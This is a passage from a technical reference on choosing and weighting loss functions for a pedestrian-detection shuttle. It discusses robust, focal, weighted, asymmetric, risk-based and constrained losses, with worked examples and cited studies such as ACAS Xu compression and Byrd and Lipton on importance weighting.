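*DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) explains the difference between squared and absolute error by the noise distribution each implies. Minimising squared error is the same as fitting a model whose errors follow a normal distribution, in which very large deviations almost never happen, so the fit changes a lot to reduce one of them. Absolute error corresponds to a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails.

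With absolute error, the gradient stays the same size as the prediction approaches the correct value, so training can overshoot. If each step moves a prediction by 10 centimetres and it is 3 centimetres too low, the next step leaves it 7 centimetres too high, and the one after that returns it to 3 centimetres too low. Engineers have to reduce the learning rate to stop this. With the Huber loss, the steps shrink automatically once the error is below δ.

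These robust losses can be a problem for a safety component because a large error may come from a real hazard. The one-parameter model estimates distance from height, so it places an adult who crouches to half their height 11 metres away at 22 metres. A faulty laser reading could produce the same 11-metre error, and the loss would discount both equally because it depends only on the error. With δ = 1 metre, the crouching pedestrian's error produces no larger a gradient than a harmless 1-metre error for someone in plain view.

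The makers should therefore look at the frames with the largest errors before they adopt a robust loss. If most of these frames have bad labels, correcting the labels is better than giving the frames less weight. If the makers still want to use the Huber loss, δ should not be much smaller than the error at which harm begins. For the shuttle, that error is 4.5 metres, the spare distance in the braking zone.

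Classification involves the same compromise. If the network gives a logit of −5 to an empty frame mislabelled "pedestrian", cross-entropy produces a nearly full-strength gradient in the wrong direction, while a loss that saturates produces very little. *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (2026) compares losses on the Digits data set with 40% of the training labels corrupted. Mean absolute error and three other losses used for noisy labels had higher accuracy and a better Brier score than cross-entropy. The test set was small, and few teams have labels that bad. A saturating loss also produces very little gradient when the network confidently misses a real pedestrian, so the shuttle's makers would be giving up the strong correction they most need.

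### When the model predicts its own uncertainty

The Gaussian log loss, which trains a network to output a distance μ together with a spread σ, can discount hard examples even when their labels are perfect. Its slope with respect to μ is

(μ − y) / σ²

An error of 2 metres produces a gradient of magnitude 8 if the network predicts a spread of 0.5 metres, but only 0.125, which is 64 times smaller, if it predicts a spread of 4 metres.

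*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) shows how this effect reinforces itself. Early in training, the network fits some regions of the data better than others. To reduce the loss, it lowers σ where it predicts well and raises σ where it predicts badly. If σ comes to match the typical error, the pull of an example is about 1 divided by its error, so an example with an error of 10 centimetres pulls 20 times as hard as one with an error of 2 metres. The network then improves mostly where it is already good, and elsewhere it treats its own failure to learn as noise in the data.

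Seitzer and colleagues demonstrated this on a sine curve with very little noise, which a small network should fit easily. With squared error, the network learned the curve in about 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian log loss, it still fitted part of the curve badly after 10 million. By then, the weighting had the same effect as drawing examples from that part about 100 times less often than uniform sampling would.

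Their remedy multiplies each example's loss by σ^(2β) and treats this factor as a constant during backpropagation. The slope for μ becomes

(μ − y) / σ^(2 − 2β)

With β = 0 this is the original loss, and with β = 1 the slope for μ is the same as with squared error. At β = 0.5, which Seitzer and colleagues recommend as a starting point, the 2-metre error gives a slope for μ that is 8 times smaller at a spread of 4 than at 0.5, instead of 64 times smaller. The best mean and variance stay the same. However, the value of the modified loss no longer measures how good the model is, so the makers would need to monitor training with the original log loss.

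In a simulated task of predicting how an object slides when an agent acts on it, β = 0.5 cut the typical prediction error from 0.0192 to 0.0064. Seitzer and colleagues found that the examples the original loss had ignored were the most important ones, because they captured non-trivial physical interactions. In estimating depth from photographs, the task closest to the shuttle's, the error fell only from 0.385 to 0.379, and the stated uncertainties scored worse. Plain squared error did slightly better than either loss, at 0.378, and was among the best losses for accuracy on all 12 of the paper's standard regression data sets.

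Discounting uncertain examples is sometimes useful, since some distances can't be predicted from the image. Seitzer and colleagues accept this and say the right choice depends on the task. For the shuttle, the frames with a high predicted spread probably include pedestrians half hidden by hedges. The makers should check whether the network's errors on these frames are still falling after its errors on the other frames have levelled off. If they need only one cautious distance estimate, the pinball loss avoids the problem, because its slope doesn't depend on any predicted uncertainty.

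### When easy examples outnumber hard ones

Weak pulls matter when there are enough of them. Some detectors, known as one-stage detectors, assess about 100,000 candidate locations in every image, of which only a handful contain an object. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, identified this imbalance as the main reason that such detectors were less accurate than slower designs that first discard most of the background. Their focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes surer of the right answer:

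L = −(1 − s)^γ log s

where s is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer and γ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose an image has 100,000 background locations with s = 0.99 and 10 objects that the network has nearly missed, with s = 0.1. The table adds up the sizes of their slopes.

| Examples | Cross-entropy | Focal loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 easy background locations | 1,000 | 0.3 |
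| 10 hard objects | 9 | 11 |

With cross-entropy, the easy locations, which the network already classifies correctly, outweigh the objects by more than 100 to 1. With focal loss, the objects outweigh the background by about 37 to 1. Lin and colleagues point out that focal loss does the reverse of a robust loss, discounting examples with small errors instead of those with large ones. Focal loss is therefore a bad match for data with many wrong labels.

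They tested each change separately on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and scored the detectors by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100.

| Training method | AP |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, standard starting values | Training failed |
| Cross-entropy, starting probability of 0.01 | 30.2 |
| The same, with the best class weight | 31.1 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 34.0 |
| Focal loss, γ = 5 | 32.2 |

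Lin and colleagues got training to work by changing the network's starting bias rather than the loss. A new network normally gives every location a probability near 0.5, so at first all 100,000 background locations produce large gradients in the same direction. Setting the bias of the last layer to −log(0.99/0.01), or about −4.6, made the network start by giving each location a 1% chance of containing an object. This takes no extra computation, and anyone building a detector for rare events can do it. For the shuttle, with pedestrians in 5% of frames, the starting bias would be about −2.9.

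"Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection" compared focal loss with hard example mining, in which each batch contains only the examples with the highest loss. With a large network, focal loss reached an average precision of 36.0, and the best version of mining reached 32.8. A variant of focal loss with a similar shape scored within 0.2 points of the original, so the exact formula made little difference.

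The price of focal loss is that its outputs are no longer probabilities. If the true probability of a pedestrian is p, the output q that minimises the expected loss for γ = 2 satisfies

p/(1 − p) = q² [q − 2(1 − q) log(1 − q)] / ((1 − q)² [1 − q − 2q log q])

An ideal model would therefore report a true probability of 0.8 as about 0.63. The distortion is far worse for rare events. The model would report a true probability of 0.0099, where the shuttle should start to brake, as about 0.15. If the makers switched to focal loss and left the threshold at 1/101, the shuttle would brake whenever the true probability exceeded about 3 in a million, so it would hardly ever move.

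Because higher true probabilities still produce higher outputs, the makers could raise the threshold to 0.15 or use the equation to convert each output back to a true probability. But the equation describes an ideal model, and focal loss does little to make a real network learn the small probabilities that the shuttle depends on. For an empty frame with an output of 0.01, the gradient of focal loss is more than 3,000 times smaller than that of cross-entropy.

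The shuttle's yes/no output doesn't have the problem that focal loss solves, in which many easy examples outweigh a few hard ones. It gives one answer per frame, and there are only 19 empty frames for each one with a pedestrian. If the network gives each empty frame an output of 0.01, their cross-entropy gradients at the logit add up to 0.19, while a single pedestrian frame with an output of 0.1 has a gradient of magnitude 0.9. Focal loss would make more sense for an additional output that draws boxes.

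An imbalance among the pedestrians may be more serious for the shuttle. Tsiolis and colleagues found that models learn classes in order of frequency, with the rarest last. They tested this by resampling the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large set of photographs, so that some were far rarer than others, and training a linear classifier on features from an existing network. The classifier learned frequent classes first, and a class that was 10 times as rare took about 15 times as long to learn, somewhat longer than the theory predicts.

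Suppose the makers add an output that classifies pedestrians by type, and walking adults appear in 1 frame in 20 but wheelchair users in only 1 in 1,000. The theory predicts that the network will take 50 times as long to learn to recognise wheelchair users as walking adults, and the ImageNet results suggest a factor closer to 100. The average loss could appear to level off long before then. Shared features might shorten the delay, because some of what the network learns about recognising other people also applies to wheelchair users.

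### Which model training selects

A large network can often classify every recorded frame correctly, and many different settings of its parameters would do so. Statisticians call such data separable. Gradient descent tends towards particular settings among these, even though the training objective doesn't single any out. For linear models trained with logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy), it moves towards the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Tsiolis and colleagues cite Soudry and colleagues (2018), among others, for this result.

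Suppose a model computes a score wx + b from one input x. Two empty frames have x = 0 and x = 1, and two frames with pedestrians have x = 3 and x = 10. Any boundary between 1 and 3 separates the empty frames from those with pedestrians. Even after the model finds such a boundary, cross-entropy stays above zero, so training can always lower it further by scaling up w and b.

With w = 1 and b = −2, the boundary is at x = 2, and the empty frame at 0 pulls 44% as hard as the one at 1. Multiplying both parameters by five leaves the boundary in place, but the frame at 0 then pulls less than 1% as hard as the one at 1. This happens because the slope of the loss falls almost exponentially with a frame's distance from the boundary multiplied by w, and w grows during training. Eventually only the frames at 1 and 3 have any noticeable influence, and their pulls balance when the boundary is halfway between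 them.

The boundary then depends on very few frames. If the recordings had not included the empty frame at 1, the boundary would have settled at 1.5, no matter how many more empty frames there were at 0. Even when a network has learned from a million frames, a few unusual ones may have determined its boundary, and a labelling error among them matters much more than one elsewhere. For a similar reason, the effect of severity weights can fade as training continues.

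As the parameters grow, the model also becomes more confident without any new evidence. In the example, the fivefold increase raises the probability for the pedestrian at x = 3 from 0.73 to 0.993. The growth is slow because the pulls weaken as the scores grow. Raising the score of the nearest frames from 5 to 10 takes roughly 150 times as many steps as it took to reach 5. Early stopping and penalties on large parameters each limit the growth.

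The theorem does not apply directly to the shuttle's network. A linear model has fixed inputs, but a deep network changes its internal features as it learns, which changes the distances between frames. If some frames are truly ambiguous and the network is too small to memorise them, the data are not separable and the parameters settle at finite values.

### Curvature and the size of a step

The learning rate has an upper limit, and the loss helps to set it. In the one-parameter distance model from the start of this reference, a learning rate of 0.4 made θ jump from 10 to 24 and back again. The reason is curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. If the objective has constant curvature c, each step multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − ηc, so training diverges if

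η > 2/c

For the two adults in that batch, the curvature is the average of 2x², which is 5, and the limit is 2/5 = 0.4.

A network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions, and the direction with the greatest curvature limits the learning rate for all of them. This limit changes during training. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that when they used the full training set to compute each step, the greatest curvature tended to rise until it was close to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stay near that value. The loss rose and fell over short periods but kept falling over longer ones, so a temporary rise does not prove that the learning rate is too high.

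Loss functions differ in curvature, which affects how high the learning rate can be. Half the squared error has a curvature of 1 everywhere with respect to a raw output. Cross-entropy has a curvature of q(1 − q) with respect to the logit, which is at most 0.25 and falls towards zero as the model becomes confident. The Huber loss has a curvature of 1 for errors smaller than δ and zero for larger ones. The Gaussian log loss has a curvature of 1/σ² with respect to μ, so if a network predicts a standard deviation of 0.05 metres for a few clear frames, the curvature for those frames rises to 400. A learning rate that worked early in training may then be far too high.

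Weights have a similar effect. If the makers multiplied the loss of the adult at 34 metres by 100, the curvature of the two-adult objective would rise from 5 to 401 and the highest stable learning rate would fall from 0.4 to about 0.005. Adam compensates for a change that scales every gradient equally, but it can't remove the difference between examples. Anyone who compares two losses without tuning the learning rate for each may only learn which one suited the existing setting.

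Curvature may also affect the quality of the final model. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* cites evidence that small batches lead to flatter (less curved) solutions than large batches do. It also cites studies in which sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours flat solutions, reduced calibration error. These are reasons to try the method, but low curvature is weak evidence in a safety case. In a network with ReLU layers, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 changes the curvature considerably without changing any output. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* notes that comparisons of curvature between networks have to correct for this.

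### Squared error against cross-entropy

Saturation is a good reason not to apply squared error after a sigmoid or softmax, but engineers can also apply it to the raw outputs, with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Hui and Belkin (2020) tested this version in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*. They removed the softmax because it seemed to impede training, as the slopes above suggest it would.

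In theory, squared error still has a weakness as a loss for classification, because it penalises correct predictions that overshoot their targets. For the four frames at x = 0, 1, 3 and 10, with targets of −1 for empty and +1 for a pedestrian, the best straight line under squared error crosses zero at x = 3.5, so the model misses the pedestrian at 3. This happens because of the frame at 10, whose target a steeper line would overshoot. However, a more flexible model could hit all four targets exactly. Hui and Belkin cite a proof by Muthukumar and colleagues that, in some settings with many more parameters than examples, squared error and the hinge loss produce the same classifier.

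Hui and Belkin compared squared error with cross-entropy on 28 tasks in language, speech and vision, using ten network designs and five random starting points for each task. They kept the settings that earlier researchers had tuned for cross-entropy, apart from the learning rate. For most tasks with 42 or more classes, they also rescaled squared error. On ImageNet, for example, they raised the target for the correct class from 1 to 30 and gave its error 15 times the weight.

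Squared error was at least as accurate as cross-entropy in 22 of the 28 tasks. Its results also varied less between starting points in 21 of them. Many of the differences were tiny. On one set of film reviews, squared error scored 94.0% and cross-entropy 93.9%, well within the variation between runs. Squared error's largest gain was on a small language task, where it scored 73.2% and cross-entropy 69.4%. Its clearest shortfall was in vision, where an EfficientNet model reached 74.6% on ImageNet with squared error and 77.0% with cross-entropy. Squared error also learned more slowly on tasks with 1,000 classes.

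These results show that cross-entropy is not always more accurate, but they don't give the shuttle's makers a reason to switch. Hui and Belkin measured accuracy, not calibration, and argued that accuracy matters more in many practical settings. Their argument doesn't apply to the shuttle, because it brakes at a probability of about 0.01.

Later findings on calibration conflict. *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) lists small calibration error as an advantage of squared error. Hui, Belkin and Wright (2023), in *Cut your Losses with Squentropy*, found the opposite in most of their tests. They measured calibration error as the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, cross-entropy and squared error both gave 97.7% accuracy, but the gap was 1.6 points for cross-entropy and 75.0 for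 squared error.

Most of that 75-point gap probably comes from the way they converted outputs into probabilities. They trained the model to output 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine, then applied a softmax to the outputs. Even with perfect outputs, the softmax gives the correct digit a confidence of only e/(e + 9), or 23%, which is about 75 points below the accuracy. Squared error on targets of 0 and 1 already trains each output to estimate the class probability, so a fairer test would use the outputs directly. However, raw outputs can fall below 0 or above 1, and the shuttle's makers would find an output of −0.02 hard to interpret when the threshold is 0.0099.

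*Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) offers some theoretical support for Hui and Belkin's results. It proves that networks trained with squared error can learn very quickly when the true probability is never close to one half (the "hard margin condition"). However, the guarantee applies to decisions at a threshold of one half, so it is of little use for a component that has to distinguish a probability of 0.005 from one of 0.02.

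Hui and colleagues propose squentropy, a loss that adds the average squared logit of the incorrect classes to cross-entropy. It had the best or tied-for-best accuracy in 24 of 34 tasks and the lowest calibration error in 26 of 32, mostly with settings tuned for cross-entropy. They suggest that it improves calibration by limiting the growth of the logits, and they list focal loss among other methods that reduce the confidence of a network's predictions.

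Lowering confidence helps if a network is overconfident, but neither method stops lowering it at the true probability. With two classes and unlimited data, an ideal model trained on squentropy would report a true probability of 0.01 as about 0.06. The shuttle would then brake for many frames in which the true probability is well below its threshold. Training with cross-entropy and then applying a correction on held-out data can also reduce overconfidence, and the makers can measure how large that correction needs to be.

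## Making dangerous errors count for more

The simplest plan for the shuttle is to train with ordinary cross-entropy and account for how harmful each kind of error is only when setting the braking threshold. Tests may show that this isn't enough, perhaps because the network gives some nearby pedestrians a probability so close to zero that no reasonable threshold would catch them. The makers can then change the training so that dangerous errors have more influence. The mildest change is to multiply some of the losses, and the most drastic is to replace the average loss with the largest one.

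### Severity weights

A severity weight multiplies the loss of one example. The training objective becomes

J(θ) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ L(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

where wᵢ might be 100 for a frame with a pedestrian in the braking zone and 1 for an empty frame. SGD works as before, except that each example's slope grows by the factor wᵢ. Drawing pedestrian frames 100 times as often has the same effect on average.

Weights are most useful when the dangerous examples are also rare. Tsiolis and colleagues found that networks tend to learn rare classes last, and a weight of 10 makes one rare example count as much in the loss as ten ordinary ones.

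However, the weighted average is noisier. Suppose the makers have 1,000 frames, of which 50 show a pedestrian, and give those 50 a weight of 100 and the rest a weight of 1. The weighted average is then about as noisy as a plain average over 71 frames, by a standard approximation, (Σw)²/Σw². The empty frames carry only 16% of the total weight, so the network also learns less about the many ways an empty road can look.

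### Counting the cost twice

Weights also change what the output means. For a frame with a true pedestrian probability p, the expected cross-entropy with a weight w on pedestrians is

−w p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

and setting its slope to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = w × p/(1 − p)

The weight multiplies the odds. With w = 100 and p = 0.05, the odds become 100 × 0.05/0.95 = 5.26, which gives the output of 0.84 mentioned earlier.

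If the makers also keep the braking threshold at 1/101, they apply the factor of 100 twice. The shuttle then brakes at a true probability of about 0.0001, as if a miss were 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop.

To apply the cost once, they can raise the threshold to match the weight.

| Weight on pedestrian frames | Ideal output when p = 0.05 | Correct threshold if a miss costs 100 stops |
|---|---|---|
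| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0099 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 1,900 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

They can also subtract log w from the logit, which is 4.6 for a weight of 100, and keep the original threshold.

The last row shows how easily weights can multiply. If pedestrians appear in 5% of frames in service but the data team selects recordings so that they appear in half of the selected frames, the selection amounts to a weight of 19. If an engineer then adds a weight of 100 in the loss, the total is 1,900, and whoever sets the threshold needs to know about both weights.

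Weights that differ between pedestrians are harder to undo. Suppose the weight depends on the exact distance, which the laser measured during recording but which can't be determined exactly from the image. The w in the formula is then the average weight of all pedestrians who would look like this one, and nobody knows that average for a new frame. The makers could fit a correction on held-out frames, without using the weights, or train a second, unweighted output for the braking decision.

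### Why weights can fade

The formula for the odds describes a network that minimizes its expected loss. A network that fits every training frame behaves differently, and the loss weights may have almost no effect on it.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using weights that ranged from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relationship between the weights and that number. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The first figure comes from majority votes over nine starting points, which makes agreement more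 likely, but the weights clearly had little effect.

The effect of the loss weights faded even when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, because the network could memorise the flipped labels too. It also faded in a language model trained to classify whether two sentences meant the same thing, but this took over 100 passes through the training data. Engineers usually fine-tune such a model for three or four passes, so a team that trains briefly may never see the problem.

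The reason lies in the maximum-margin behaviour of cross-entropy on separable data. Take the earlier example with empty frames at x = 0 and 1 and pedestrians at x = 3 and 10, and write the model's score as k(x − c), where c is the boundary and k the steepness. If both pedestrians have a weight of 100, the boundary with the lowest loss for a given steepness is at about

c = 2 − log(100)/(2k) = 2 − 2.3/k

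At k = 5 the weight moves the boundary from 2 to about 1.5, which favours pedestrians, but at k = 10 it moves the boundary only to 1.8, and at k = 50 only to 1.95. The effect shrinks because the weight is equivalent to a fixed shift of 4.6 units in the score, while training keeps increasing the scores.

This makes the double-counting problem worse, because the right correction depends on how long the network trained. Subtracting 4.6 from the logit is right for a network at the minimum of the expected loss but may be far too much for one that has memorised its frames. Byrd and Lipton measured decisions, not probabilities, so their results don't show how large the remaining shift would be. The makers have to measure it on held-out frames.

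One remedy is to stop the scores from growing. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters restored some of the weights' effect, while dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, also preserved some of the effect, for reasons they couldn't fully explain. Early stopping works because it ends training before the weights' effect fades. But these methods make how much a weight counts depend on an unrelated setting. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) repeats this objection, and Byrd and Lipton ask how anyone could choose the penalty that produces the intended weighting.

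Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a theoretical basis for the fading in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Their analysis covers non-linear networks that can separate the data. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) traces the problem to losses with an exponential tail, such as cross-entropy, and proposes losses with a polynomial tail instead. If the loss falls as 1/m for a large margin m, its slope falls as 1/m². With a weight of 100 on the pedestrian frame, the two frames' pulls on the boundary then balance when the pedestrian's margin is ten times the empty frame's. In the four-frame example, the boundary settles at about 1.18 and stays there however steep the model becomes.

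Another approach builds the margin into the loss. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) combines two adjustments to the logits in its vector-scaling loss. The first adds a constant to the logit, but its effect fades just as a weight's does. The second multiplies the logit. If the makers divide the score by 3 for pedestrian frames only, the loss of a pedestrian frame is log(1 + e^(−m/3)), and the network has to give pedestrians about three times the margin of empty frames. The boundary in the example then approaches 1.5 as training continues. The paper proves that, for linear models, the multiplicative adjustment gives rare classes a larger margin.

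Neither kind of loss gives the shuttle a true probability, so the makers would still have to recalibrate the output. A cruder option is to discard some of the empty frames. Byrd and Lipton found that this changed the network's decisions where weights had failed to, and they suggest it for large data sets. Discarding frames changes the odds as a weight does, so the makers would also have to change the threshold.

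### Weights from distance and time

A weight that treats every pedestrian alike spends effort on people 60 metres away. The safety-adapted loss of Lyssenko and colleagues, which helped two detectors find four or five more of 159 critical pedestrians, gives each person a criticality score

κ = (2κ_c + κ_d)/3

The distance part, κ_d, is 1 − (d/d_max)², which is 1 at the bumper and 0 at a chosen maximum distance. The collision part, κ_c, has the same shape but uses time. For this they calculate every position that the car and the pedestrian could reach, and take the first moment at which the two sets overlap. The score then lowers the exponent of the focal loss:

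L = −α(1 − s)^(2 − κ) log s

where s is the probability that the network gave to the correct answer and α is a constant.

The loss mainly strengthens detections that are borderline or already good, rather than favouring the worst errors, and its effect is gentler than it looks. For a pedestrian with κ = 1, the slope with respect to the logit is 1.4 times as large as with the ordinary focal loss at s = 0.5, and nearly seven times as large at s = 0.9. At s = 0.1, where the network has almost missed the pedestrian, the slope is about 8% smaller. Strengthening borderline detections may be enough to lift some of them over the detection threshold.

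Lyssenko and colleagues also tried simply lowering the exponent to 1 for every pedestrian. With this change, the RetinaNet detector found 89.9% of the critical pedestrians, compared with 90.6% under the safety-adapted loss, a difference of about one person. The FCOS detector found 83.0%, compared with 95.0%. The case for weighting by criticality therefore depends heavily on the FCOS result.

They also tested distance alone, without the collision part. The share of critical pedestrians found stayed the same in both detectors, but the share of detections that were real fell from 77.8% to 72.1% in RetinaNet and from 32.2% to 29.1% in FCOS. On the shuttle, false detections could cause needless stops. They trained with the new loss for only about four passes through the data, so the results don't show whether the gain would last with longer training.

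### Asymmetric losses

An asymmetric loss depends on the direction of an error as well as its size, and it works with existing training algorithms. The pinball loss is one example, and engineers can make others by multiplying part of an existing loss by a factor.

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, used a loss function that penalizes dangerous errors more heavily when they compressed the decision table of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. For each of 120 million situations, the table scores five possible instructions: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The aircraft follows the instruction with the highest score. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified avionics, so they trained a 2.4-megabyte network to reproduce it.

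With plain squared error the scores were accurate but the instructions often changed, because the best and second-best scores in the table are often close. The researchers therefore multiplied the squared error when the network scored the best instruction too low or any other too high:

L = Σ c_a (Q̂_a − Q_a)²

Here Q_a is the table's score for instruction a and Q̂_a is the network's. The multiplier c_a is 1 for harmless errors, a larger number for overestimating the score of one of the four worse instructions, and four times that number for underestimating the score of the best one. When the table's best instruction was a turn, the network trained with this loss chose the same turn in 90–94% of cases, up from 72–74% with squared error.

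The method suits this task because the table has an exact answer for every situation. A perfect network would have zero loss with or without the multipliers, so they only affect the direction of the remaining errors. The shuttle's distance labels vary between frames that look alike, so an asymmetric loss would also change the quantity its network is trained to estimate.

A later test exposed a different failure. ACAS Xu adjusts its scores during flight by subtracting penalties, such as one that discourages ending a strong turn too early. The asymmetric loss had pushed the best score up and the others down, so these penalties no longer changed the network's choice as often as they should. Suppose the table scores two instructions at 10 and 9. A penalty of 2 on the first lowers it to 8, so the system picks the second. If the network scores them at 11 and 8, the same penalty lowers the first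 only to 9, and the system still picks it.

Julian and colleagues fixed this by adding the in-flight costs to the table before working out which instruction was best, then using that instruction in the loss. The shuttle's double-counted costs had too much effect, while the in-flight costs had too little, but both problems arose because training had changed the numbers that a later rule used.

They simulated 10 million encounters to compare the versions, which by then used 45 small networks for speed.

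| Version | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Share of encounters with a reversed instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 1.47 | 2.7% |
| First set of networks | 1.85 | 4.8% |
| After removing a jump in the training scores | 1.56 | 4.4% |
| After also training with in-flight costs | 1.45 | 3.1% |

The first set of networks used the asymmetric loss but was still 25% worse than the table on near collisions. The final set roughly matched the table but reversed instructions more often. Choosing the right instruction more often in a static comparison was not enough to make the aircraft safer.

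### Losses from a model of the downstream risk

Instead of guessing which errors matter, engineers can simulate what happens after each one. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, add a simulated risk to the ordinary loss:

L_R = L(s, ŝ) + λ ρ(s, ŝ − s)

Here s is the true state, ŝ is the network's estimate and ρ is the risk of making that error in that state. The calculation of ρ starts from an assumed rate for each error the perception system could make later on. Dynamic programming, which solves the last time step first and moves backwards, then gives a distribution of total cost over all the possible futures. The risk is the average of either the whole distribution or only its highest costs.

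In their introductory example, a network estimates a pendulum's lean from camera images, and a motor uses the estimate to keep the pendulum upright. If the pendulum leans by 0.2 radians and the network estimates 0.4, the motor still pushes the right way. If the network estimates zero, the error is the same size, but the motor does nothing. Adding the risk term raised the average time before the pendulum fell from 234 steps to 492, out of a possible 500.

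The main test used a simulated camera system that detects other aircraft. Corso and colleagues trained three networks for each method and ran 1,000 encounters, each of which would end in a near collision if the aircraft took no action. The best method reduced near collisions by 37%, but it combined the new risk-based loss with new training data. The data alone achieved 33%, so most of the improvement came from the data. They describe the effect of the loss alone as a slight increase in safety.

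They chose the data by how much worse the worst error in each state would be than no error, rather than by how dangerous the state is. At 20 km/h, the shuttle would hit a pedestrian 5 metres ahead at about 17 km/h even if it detected them at once, so detection makes little difference. At 11 metres, whether the shuttle detects the pedestrian determines whether it hits them. Lyssenko and colleagues' score is highest for the nearest pedestrians, so it may put some of the emphasis on cases where detection makes little difference.

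For the aircraft detector, ρ is the average of the risk of a miss and the risk of a detection, weighted by the network's confidence. Corso and colleagues left out false alarms because false alarms don't cause collisions. That omission would be serious in the shuttle, where a needless stop can hurt a passenger. Suppose the shuttle's makers add 100(1 − q) to the cross-entropy of every pedestrian frame. An ideal network then outputs 0.81 when the true probability is 0.05, and 0.095 when it is 0.0099. Subtracting a constant from the logit can't correct this, because the added term doesn't multiply the odds by a fixed factor.

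The method also depends on the simulator and the assumed errors. The test encounters followed straight lines, and the calculation assumes that perception uses only the current state, which rules out systems that smooth their estimates over time. Corso and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee safety and that such systems still need separate testing.

In *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024) take severity weights directly from a driving simulator. They score each drive using four rules, which cover collisions, insufficient clearance, unnecessary braking and lack of progress. When a wrong detection leads to a violation, they replace it with the correct answer and multiply that answer's log-probability by the violation score. They describe this as reinforcement learning, but it closely resembles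 cross-entropy weighted by severity.

In clear weather, the detector trained only on the rules was right about 84% of the objects that affected the scores (those ahead in the same lane), compared with 54% for a detector trained only on accuracy. It did worse on all other objects, at 58% compared with 66%. A detector trained on both aims was right about 78% of the objects that affected the scores and 68% of the others, but its collision score in clear weather was slightly worse than with accuracy alone, at 45.7 compared with 42.8. Fan and colleagues don't report how much these figures vary between training runs, and each training pass used only five drives of 100 steps.

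### Limits as constraints

If the requirement is a limit and not a price, the makers can train to the limit. They minimise J(θ) subject to M(θ) ≤ m, where M is the miss rate and m might be 1 in 1,000. The usual method turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable multiplier λ:

J(θ) + λ (M(θ) − m)

Training alternates between two steps. SGD updates θ with λ fixed, and then the program updates λ:

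λ_new = max(0, λ + η (M(θ) − m))

With η = 100, a measured miss rate of 0.021 raises λ from 0 to 2, and a rate of 0.011 at the next check raises it to 3. Once the rate drops below the limit, λ falls slowly. The multiplier λ is a severity weight that the program adjusts until the network meets the limit.

Because the miss rate has no useful slope, *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) uses two versions of the constraint: a smooth substitute for updating θ and the real count for updating the multiplier λ. Since λ responds to actual misses, a crude substitute can't by itself cause the algorithm to get wrong whether the network meets the limit. The algorithm returns the whole series of models from training, and its theory applies to a model chosen from that series at random. A reviewer would probably find it hard to accept a shuttle that picks its pedestrian detector at random,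 so the makers would have to select one model and test it again.

Rare errors make the multiplier unreliable. A batch of 32 frames contains one or two pedestrians on average, too few to estimate a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, so the program has to count misses over many thousands of frames before each update of λ. The problem is worse if the network memorises its training frames, because its training miss rate is then zero, λ falls to zero, and the constraint stops having any effect, however many pedestrians the network misses on new recordings. Measuring M on separate frames helps, but training then adapts to those frames too, so the final check needs a third set.

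For one limit on one yes/no output, setting the threshold on held-out data is easier than training with a constraint. Constraints are more useful when several limits apply together. Suppose the shuttle must miss no more than 1 in 1,000 people in each of three groups: adults, children and wheelchair users. A threshold low enough for the group the network detects worst might stop the shuttle constantly, and the software can't use a different threshold for each group because it doesn't know who is there. Training with three multipliers, one for each limit, can improve the network's detection of the group it misses too often.

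### Training on the worst cases

The most drastic change is to stop minimising the average. Conditional value-at-risk, used earlier to choose an action, can also serve as a training objective. For the worst fraction a of the losses, it is

min over t of [ t + (1/a) × average of max(0, L − t) ]

The program computes the loss for each frame in a batch, keeps the fraction a of frames with the largest losses, and averages their gradients. With a = 5% and a batch of 100 frames, only five frames affect each training step.

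Those five often include frames that the network should not learn from. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the batch contains one mislabelled frame on average, and a good network gives it a very high loss. About a fifth of each training step then goes towards learning wrong labels. The method also concentrates on frames that nobody could classify, such as one where a van completely hides the pedestrian.

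Training on the worst group avoids some of this, because a few bad labels hardly change a group's average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into groups g and minimise the largest group average:

max over g of E_g[L]

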